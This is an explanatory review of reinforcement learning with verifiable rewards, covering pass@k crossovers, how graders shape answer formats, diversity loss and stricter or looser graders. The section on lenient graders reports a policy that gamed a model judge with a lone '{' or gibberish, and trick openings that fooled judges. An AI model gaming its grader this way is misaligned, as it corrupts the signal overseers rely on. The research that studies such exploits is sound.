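Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the base model averages 96% and the trained model reaches 50%.

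Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

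Many of the trained models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, whose gains on multiple-choice tests Lyu traced largely to answer format. Format can't explain the whole crossover. If training had taught a model only where to write its answer, the base model would catch up at large $k$, because a few of its many attempts would have the right format by chance, but it would not overtake the trained model. The base model's lead suggests that training made some correct solutions too rare to sample.

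A more serious concern is that a model given enough attempts may guess the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These small samples suggest that guessing doesn't explain how many problems the base models can solve, at least on problems of this kind.

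*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. This measure counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a judge model approves the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer. The paper reports that base models often get the right answer through flawed reasoning, and that trained models reason soundly far more consistently.

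That measure depends on the judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports an audit that planted errors in solutions. With two of the judge models, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, approval fell sharply when only the final answer was wrong but rose again when the same wrong answer appeared throughout the reasoning. These two mostly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The measure's original judge approved most of the wrong answers. The audit weakens the case against Yue and colleagues, though it doesn't settle how often base models reason badly.

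The crossover also varies with the model and the task. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 7B model and its base crossed on AIME, but a trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base throughout. On a set of synthetic logic puzzles, training extended the range of problems both sizes could solve. Yue and colleagues, however, saw a crossover for a 32B model trained with DAPO. Both 32B models started from Qwen2.5-32B, so the difference must come from the training recipe or the test conditions.

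Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning mostly makes them more frequent, which raises pass@k much more at small $k$ than at large $k$. If it has the separate skills but rarely combines them, training can make new problems solvable, as long as the model samples some successes to learn from. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and improved performance at large $k$ as well. When the model was first trained to imitate written solutions, reinforcement learning narrowed its outputs instead. If that holds generally, some of the loss of variety that researchers attribute to reinforcement learning depends on the imitation stage before it.

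Pass@k reveals little about style because it counts solved problems regardless of method. If a model can solve a problem by algebra or by counting, and training removes one method, its pass@k can remain at 100%. In *Echo Chamber*, the 150M model went from three formats to one with only a slight fall in pass@64. In *Select and Improve*, first-attempt accuracy rose to nearly 100% while the model stopped using one of two valid methods on each puzzle. Pass@k can also fall while style stays varied, since a model may lose its rare solutions to hard problems but still box some answers and write others in sentences. To learn whether a convention has taken over, researchers have to sort the correct answers by form and count them.

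The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes only 1% to 4% of tokens, and that the new token is always among the base model's five most likely choices. These small changes can still alter a format completely, since a few tokens decide whether an answer goes in a box.

### When released models became alike

Measuring how similar released models' outputs are seldom shows which part of training made them similar. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) comes closest to showing this, because it studies two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on ranked answers, and the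 third is RLVR.

Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The requests came from the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), and models were already known to answer them in similar ways. The researchers used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and RLVR each raised it only modestly.

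In these two families, most of the sameness in ideas was present before any training with preference data or a grader. The later stages may have a stronger effect than this suggests, because they started from a model that already had little variety. RLVR graders also don't normally score metaphors, so a large effect on requests for metaphors would have been surprising.

The similarity measure captures ideas better than conventions. Fortier and colleagues noticed more formatting, such as bold type, in sample answers after RLVR, and formatting is closer to what a grader's author might influence. However, they give examples rather than counts, and without a comparison run, the change could come from ordinary drift.

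To find out where the shared ideas come from, they trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. This training included no metaphors about the test topics, yet the model favored a single image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. Adding one example with the favorite image raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example with an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model picked it up only after five to seven copies. The preferences evidently came from pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthened them much more easily than it introduced new ones.

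Imitation may matter so much because it changes how answers begin. Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, found that imitation shifted the probabilities of opening tokens considerably, while reinforcement learning did so only late in training. They suggest that a reward at the end of an answer gives little information about its first words. But reinforcement learning isn't always slow to change openings. The 150M models in *Echo Chamber* switched within one epoch to a format recognizable from its first line, and models in Egashira and colleagues' experiment quickly learned to open with "Certainly!" when the grader rewarded it.

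### Variety in generated code

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared 24 models with human programmers on 1,000 coding contest problems. Each model wrote 50 programs per problem, and the researchers kept the correct ones. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct solutions a set contains. It ranges from 1, if all the solutions are alike, to the size of the set, if none are similar. Human solutions averaged 14.27. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 4.84, about a third as much.

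The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human solutions to each problem came from many people, and one programmer would be unlikely to write 25 different solutions. Pooling programs from all 24 models makes the comparison fairer, but it raised the score only to 6.69. The models also tended to use whichever of two reference approaches was more popular among people. This suggests that the models share tendencies, perhaps from similar pretraining data.

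The models could still produce much of the missing variety. When a prompt told Gemma-4-31B to write a solution unlike its earlier ones, its score rose to 8.83, higher than all 24 models together without such a prompt. On 412 problems with at least 25 correct model solutions and 25 correct human solutions, it reached 70.5% of the human score. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers along with their probabilities, also increased variety. A low score under an ordinary prompt therefore reflects a model's default choices more than a complete loss of the alternatives.

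Jangra and Muresan don't isolate the effect of any training stage. Some of their 24 models, such as Code Llama, date from 2023, before the recipe that introduced the term RLVR, and none of these older models scored higher than Gemini. RLVR therefore can't be the only cause of low variety, although weaker models also score lower because they produce fewer correct programs.

*Beyond pass@k* (2026) offers better evidence on reinforcement learning itself because it changes the training objective. It uses a plagiarism detector to discourage a model from writing near-copies of its own programs. After this training, the model's correct programs fell into a larger number of distinct groups. For one problem, which was to decide whether some numbers in a set add up to a target, the groups included a table of reachable sums and a recursive search. Results were more mixed on harder problem sets. Standard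 training evidently discards some variety that another objective would keep.

### Separating the grader from the training method

Abdulsalam and colleagues derive a formula that helps to show how the two causes combine. Take a group of $G$ attempts, of which $n$ succeed, and a feature that appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO then strengthens or weakens the feature roughly in proportion to

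$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

the share of successes that have it minus the share of failures that have it.

Suppose that four of eight programs are correct, and that three of the correct ones and two of the wrong ones use single quotation marks. Under a fair grader, the share using single quotation marks is $3/4 - 2/4 = 0.25$ higher among passing programs than among failing ones, so the update favors single quotation marks by chance. In another group it may favor double ones. A grader that requires single quotation marks passes only three programs, all of which have them, and fails five, two of which have them, so the difference rises to $3/3 - 2/5 = 0.6$. The strict grader favors single quotation marks in every group where both kinds appear among the correct programs, while chance differences tend to cancel unless one kind becomes more common early in training.

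A single trained model can't show which of these happened, so a researcher needs two copies of one model whose training differs only in which forms the grader accepts. At regular points, the researcher would sort the correct answers by form, including those that the strict grader rejects. If $s_A(t)$ is the share of form A among correct answers at step $t$, the grader's effect is

$$E_A(t) = s_A^{\text{strict}}(t) - s_A^{\text{fair}}(t)$$

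Comparing a model before and after training can give a badly wrong estimate of the grader's effect. Take the 150M model that began with 28% TinyGSM solutions and 62% OpenMathInstruct1 solutions, and suppose for simplicity that these shares also hold among its correct answers. Under a fair grader, it ends up writing almost only TinyGSM. If a strict grader accepted only TinyGSM, that format's share would rise by about 70 points, but the grader's effect would be close to zero because the share would have risen anyway. If the grader accepted only OpenMathInstruct1 and the model complied, that format's share would rise by just 38 points, from 62% to 100%, but the grader's effect would be nearly 100 points because the format would otherwise have almost disappeared.

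One pair of runs would not be enough, since chance can decide which form becomes dominant under a fair grader. The strict run would probably also learn more slowly at first, because fewer of its answers get rewarded. The researcher should therefore compare the two copies at equal accuracy as well as after equal numbers of updates.

Published studies have run parts of this experiment. Chang and colleagues compared a strict and a permissive grader, but with one seed and a format that the prompt had requested. Egashira and colleagues tested a ban on `\[`, an unstated convention, but compared the runs mainly by accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tracked the share of each format throughout training but had no strict grader. No published study appears to compare strict and permissive graders over several seeds while tracking the share of each format, for a convention that the prompt leaves open.

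The *Echo Chamber* models would be good for testing this because Zhao and colleagues have released their code, the smaller models have only 150 million parameters, and a program can already recognize the three formats. The main change would be a reward function that gives no reward for answers in two of them.

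## Training with graders that accept more forms

Several groups have retrained a model with a grader that accepts more forms of an answer, mostly to raise accuracy and not to study which forms the model writes. Their results still bear on whether the grader causes a model's conventions. If the model writes different forms after the change, the narrower grader was shaping its answers. A change in accuracy alone is harder to interpret, because the wider grader also rewards more answers, so the model may learn faster without writing its answers any differently.

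### One test, strict and rewritten

Suppose a training task reads: "Write a function `find_duplicates(items)` that returns a list of the values that occur more than once in `items`. Include each such value once." The task author's solution happens to sort its result, and the test compares the model's output with that sorted list.

```python
assert find_duplicates([2, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4]) == [1, 2, 3]
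```

The task doesn't mention order. A rewritten test checks only what it does mention.

```python
result = find_duplicates([2, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4])
assert isinstance(result, list)
assert sorted(result) == [1, 2, 3]
```

Here are three valid solutions and a wrong one under both tests.

| Solution | Result | Strict test | Rewritten test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the duplicates | [1, 2, 3] | Pass | Pass |
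| Keeps the order of first appearance | [2, 3, 1] | Fail | Pass |
| Adds a value when it comes up a second time | [3, 1, 2] | Fail | Pass |
| Adds a value every time it comes up again (wrong) | [3, 1, 2, 3] | Fail | Fail |

If a GRPO group contains two copies of each solution, the strict test gives the two sorting solutions an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so four correct solutions get the same penalty as the two wrong ones. With the rewritten test, the six correct solutions get +0.58 and the two wrong ones get −1.73.

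It is easy to loosen the test too far. Comparing `set(result)` with `{1, 2, 3}` also ignores order, but a set drops repeated values, so the wrong solution would pass. All eight programs would then get the same reward and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The author could also keep the strict test and add "in ascending order" to the task, which turns the convention into an instruction. (Any of these tests needs more inputs, since a function that always returns `[1, 2, 3]` passes them all.)

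### Rescuing correct answers that the rules reject

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a small language model to a mathematics grader so that it would accept more forms of answer. They first measured how often Prime Verifier, a popular rule-based checker, was wrong. A 7B reasoning model answered problems from Big-Math, a large public collection, four times each, and Xu and colleagues kept the 226,000 boxed answers that the checker rejected. Two language models then compared each answer with the key, and both judged 87,000 of them correct, which is the 38.5% of rejections that Gupta and Joshi cite. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, as when the key read "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd".

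When Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with this checker, about 20% of all attempts were correct answers that it marked wrong. Early in training, it marked every attempt wrong for half of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. The checker's errors therefore left about 15% of the questions without a usable signal. Later in training, the checker and the language models differed less in how many questions gave a usable signal.

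One would expect this if the policies were learning to write accepted forms, but greater accuracy could have the same effect, and Xu and colleagues did not count the forms the policies used. They suggest instead that the policies kept exploring formats the checker couldn't read. Their evidence is that the share of questions with at least one wrongful rejection climbed to about half, but this share is cumulative, so it can't fall whatever the policies do.

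TinyV is a 1.5B Qwen model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 159,000 examples. It takes the question, the key and the model's answer as input, and returns "True" or "False". It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, and adds 6% to the training time. The table gives final accuracy in percent. The first two runs for each model used questions chosen because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected answers to them.

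| Model | Grader and questions | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules, easily checked questions | 53.0 | 72.6 | 38.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules and TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |
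| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules, easily checked questions | 55.8 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 36.1 |

HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues built from cases where Prime Verifier had failed. TinyV raised accuracy on it by 10.0 and 6.4 points, but the average gain across the other three tests was only 0.2 and 1.6 points. Runs with TinyV also improved faster.

The scoring may explain part of this contrast. Xu and colleagues used a language model to score HardVerify-Math but Prime Verifier to score the other three tests. If training with TinyV preserved forms that Prime Verifier rejects, the model would lose points for them on those three. Someone could check this by counting the correct answers in the saved outputs that Prime Verifier marks wrong. Until then, the experiment shows that the strict checker held back learning on questions with awkward answers, but not whether it changed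 how the model writes.

Cai and colleagues use TinyV to estimate the error rate that their reward correction needs. Suppose the rules accept 40 answers and reject 60, and TinyV rechecks a random 15 of the 60 and finds 3 correct. About 12 of the 60 are probably correct, so the rules reject about 12 of 52 correct answers, a false negative rate of 23%. Sampling takes fewer checks than rechecking every rejection, but the correction still has the weakness described earlier when errors depend on an answer's form.

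### Training only on answers that are easy to check

Developers can avoid most wrongful rejections by keeping only questions with simple answers. The third run for each model in the table tests this by training on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, a dataset whose answers are mostly plain numbers or simple expressions. These runs had the lowest scores on HardVerify-Math, 5.6 and 6.8 points below runs that used the same checker on harder-to-check questions.

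Xu and colleagues conclude that training on simple answers leaves a model unprepared for complicated ones. Chang and colleagues trained a model on whole-number answers, and it later wrote 50 for −50, which shows how such a gap might arise. But Xu and colleagues' runs on harder-to-check questions may have benefited from familiar material, because those questions came from Big-Math, which also supplied half of HardVerify-Math. And of the three Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, the one trained on easily checked questions had the best AMC score.

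### When the policy exploits a lenient grader

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues followed their audit of answer checkers with training runs. They kept the rules but had an unmodified 1.5B reasoning model recheck every answer the rules rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this combined grader averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Training took 25.7% longer. The training questions came from DeepScaleR, where answers are supposedly easy to check, so a grader that accepts more forms can help even on such questions. On general science questions, where the rules recognized only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

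Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But after about 450 training iterations with this judge, the policy's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The best version of the policy scored 55.6%, barely better than the policy trained with the rules alone.

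This is a serious argument for strict graders. A program that compares the contents of a box with a key rejects gibberish, and if the prompt asks for the box, the policy only has to follow an instruction. The experiments by Egashira and colleagues also support strict grading, since rejecting `\[` barely reduced accuracy but rewarding "python" ruined it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes attacking graders with altered answers before training, concludes that training amplifies a grader's tendency to accept wrong answers. Avoiding this seems well worth losing some variety.

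A grader can accept more correct forms without accepting more wrong answers. The rewritten duplicates test accepts three orders and still rejects the faulty program. How easily a model judge is fooled depends heavily on its design. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick answer on a range of judges. Openings such as a claim that the answer is correct fooled the fine-tuned judge 35% of the time, but fooled xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, 0.2% of the time. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

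The unmodified 1.5B judge accepted meaningless symbols in 23.6% of the tests, but the policy never exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the exploit. A stronger one might find it, so this single run is only limited evidence that the judge is safe to train with. They recommend using rules alone where rules recognize nearly all correct answers, and otherwise rules backed by a judge like xVerify.

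Stating the format also solves only part of the problem, since "Put your answer in a box" settles where the answer goes but not whether 0.028672 is accepted in place of 448/15625. TinyV reads only what is in the box but accepts any equivalent content. This seems a sensible compromise, but the policy still learns to box its answers, and four of the five Qwen models that Chang and colleagues trained with boxes then often ignored requests for another format. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* itself warns that a stricter grader is not always better, and that graders in real use may have to accept several formats.

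### Trying several solutions before training

Running a second correct solution through a grader can reveal a convention that the reference solution hides. HardTests (He et al.), a set of 26,600 contest problems, does something close to this. It runs up to eight correct human-written programs for each problem on generated inputs, and keeps the results as tests only if two of the programs give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs. For 25.4% of the problems, judging equivalence requires one of the special comparisons described earlier.

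To measure recall, He and colleagues ran other programs through the finished tests and compared the verdicts with official ones, mostly from the contest websites. The table compares HardTests with the tests in TACO, an older dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Programs written by | Recall, TACO | Recall, HardTests | Precision, TACO | Precision, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79.0 | 91.7 | 61.0 | 79.2 |
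| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.9 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 96.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| People | 80.8 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 79.1 |

HardTests accepted far more of the correct programs and, except among human-written ones, was also better at keeping out incorrect programs. The two goals conflicted little here. When He and colleagues added large and deliberately awkward inputs to the simple ones a language model had written directly, precision rose by 12 to 37 points and recall fell by less than 2.

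They then trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. On 105 new problems, the model trained with HardTests solved 39.4% at the first attempt and 64.8% within ten attempts. The model trained with TACO's tests solved 37.0% and 57.1%, and the starting model 38.5% and 56.2%. The two trained models differed by eight problems at ten attempts. In their summary, He and colleagues attribute this difference to harder tests, but recall changed along with precision, so it's unclear how much came from accepting more correct programs.

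Most training tasks don't come with eight human solutions. *ARE* (2025), a platform for building and testing agent environments, tests the grader on variants of the reference solution, some that should pass and some that should fail. These tests catch only problems that someone anticipated, so the paper also compares the grader's verdicts with human labels on 450 real agent runs.

*VerifierBench* (2026) scores agent-written graders on several valid and invalid solutions per task. In one task, an agent has to apply for a credit card and record why a customer is closing an account, and it may look up the customer's past disputes. One generated grader left this lookup off its list of permitted operations, so it would reject an agent that did the lookup. Testing the grader only on a reference solution that skips the lookup would not expose the mistake.

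*Good Benchmarks* (2026) attributes such faults to writing graders by working backwards from one solution. As a quick test of fairness, it suggests temporarily adding the method and some hints to the instruction and checking whether an agent can now pass. If the agent passes only with the hints, the task may just be hard, or the grader may require something that the original instruction left out. However, reviewers can go too far in looking for missing requirements. One model flagged an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person is less than three meters tall.

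### Stated interfaces, varied formats and several authors

When a grader does need a particular name or order, the author can state it in the task, as the specifications in Mehta and colleagues' training set did. This makes the grader fair, but it doesn't preserve variety. If the duplicates task asks for ascending order, the other two orders become wrong answers, and the policy gets no practice choosing among the three.

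Varying the required format from task to task should do more to keep a policy flexible. If every prompt asks for a box, a policy can earn full reward by always using one. If half the prompts ask for `####` instead, that policy fails half the time, so it has to follow the request to earn full reward. Qwen3-Coder-Next's report found that more tool-command templates led to better scores, which fits this reasoning, although the finding is about scores, not attachment to a format. A more direct experiment would train on both markers and then ask for a third not seen in training, such as a line starting with "Answer:".

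Having several people write the graders helps only if their habits roughly cancel out. Egashira and colleagues' runs with alternating graders suggest that adding fair graders may not undo a model's habit.

Two authors could also each write a grader for the same task, and a solution would pass if either grader accepted it. Suppose each grader rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would reject only 4% of correct solutions but accept nearly 10% of wrong ones. If the same model wrote both graders, their errors would probably overlap, and adding the second grader would prevent fewer wrong rejections.

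### Rewarding variety among correct answers

Xu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and He and colleagues measured accuracy but not the variety of forms. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its benchmark, ModeBench, has tasks with several valid solutions, such as coloring a graph or writing a Python function. The grader identifies which solution the model produced and whether it is correct.

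Counting different correct solutions would favor accurate models, which simply have more correct solutions to count. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead take two correct answers at random and ask how likely they are to differ. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, this probability is

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

For the duplicates task, a policy that used the three orders equally often would score $1 - 3 \times (1/3)^2$, or about 0.67. A policy that used sorted order 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time would score about 0.19.

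d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of task with three reinforcement learning methods, using five random seeds. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python tasks, the starting model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after one of the methods the number was as low as 22. The grader paid the same for every valid solution, so its preferences can't be the cause. Widening a strict grader therefore removes one pressure toward a single form and leaves another in place.

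To counter that pressure, d'Aliberti and colleagues save the first correct example of each different solution the policy finds for a training problem. They keep training on the saved examples with equal weight, however rarely the policy still produces them. For a 0.5B model, one version of this replay method nearly doubled both the share of problems solved within eight attempts and the effective number of different solutions, compared with standard training. Weighting the saved solutions equally preserved more variety than weighting them by how often the policy had found them.

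Other methods change the reward or the update to favor variety directly. In the same comparison, one called GAPO nearly tripled the effective number of solutions on a meal-planning task, but it and the competing methods produced gains only on particular kinds of task. A stronger KL penalty also preserved variety, but on average it reduced accuracy.

How much variety a method preserves can depend on the measure. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct answers from a Qwen2.5 model after several kinds of training. On AMC problems, GRPO lowered all three of the paper's measures of variety. R1-Zero-Div, which rewards variety, raised one measure from the starting model's 0.58 to a perfect 1.00 but lowered another from 0.57 to 0.25, below GRPO's 0.47. A policy can evidently learn to vary in the ways the reward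 measures while becoming more uniform in others.

The grader's author therefore also has to choose which differences matter. If a variety reward for the duplicates task counted order as a difference, the policy could earn it by shuffling its lists, which is not useful. Replay is also limited to solutions that the policy has produced and the grader has accepted, so with the strict duplicates test it would save only sorted lists.
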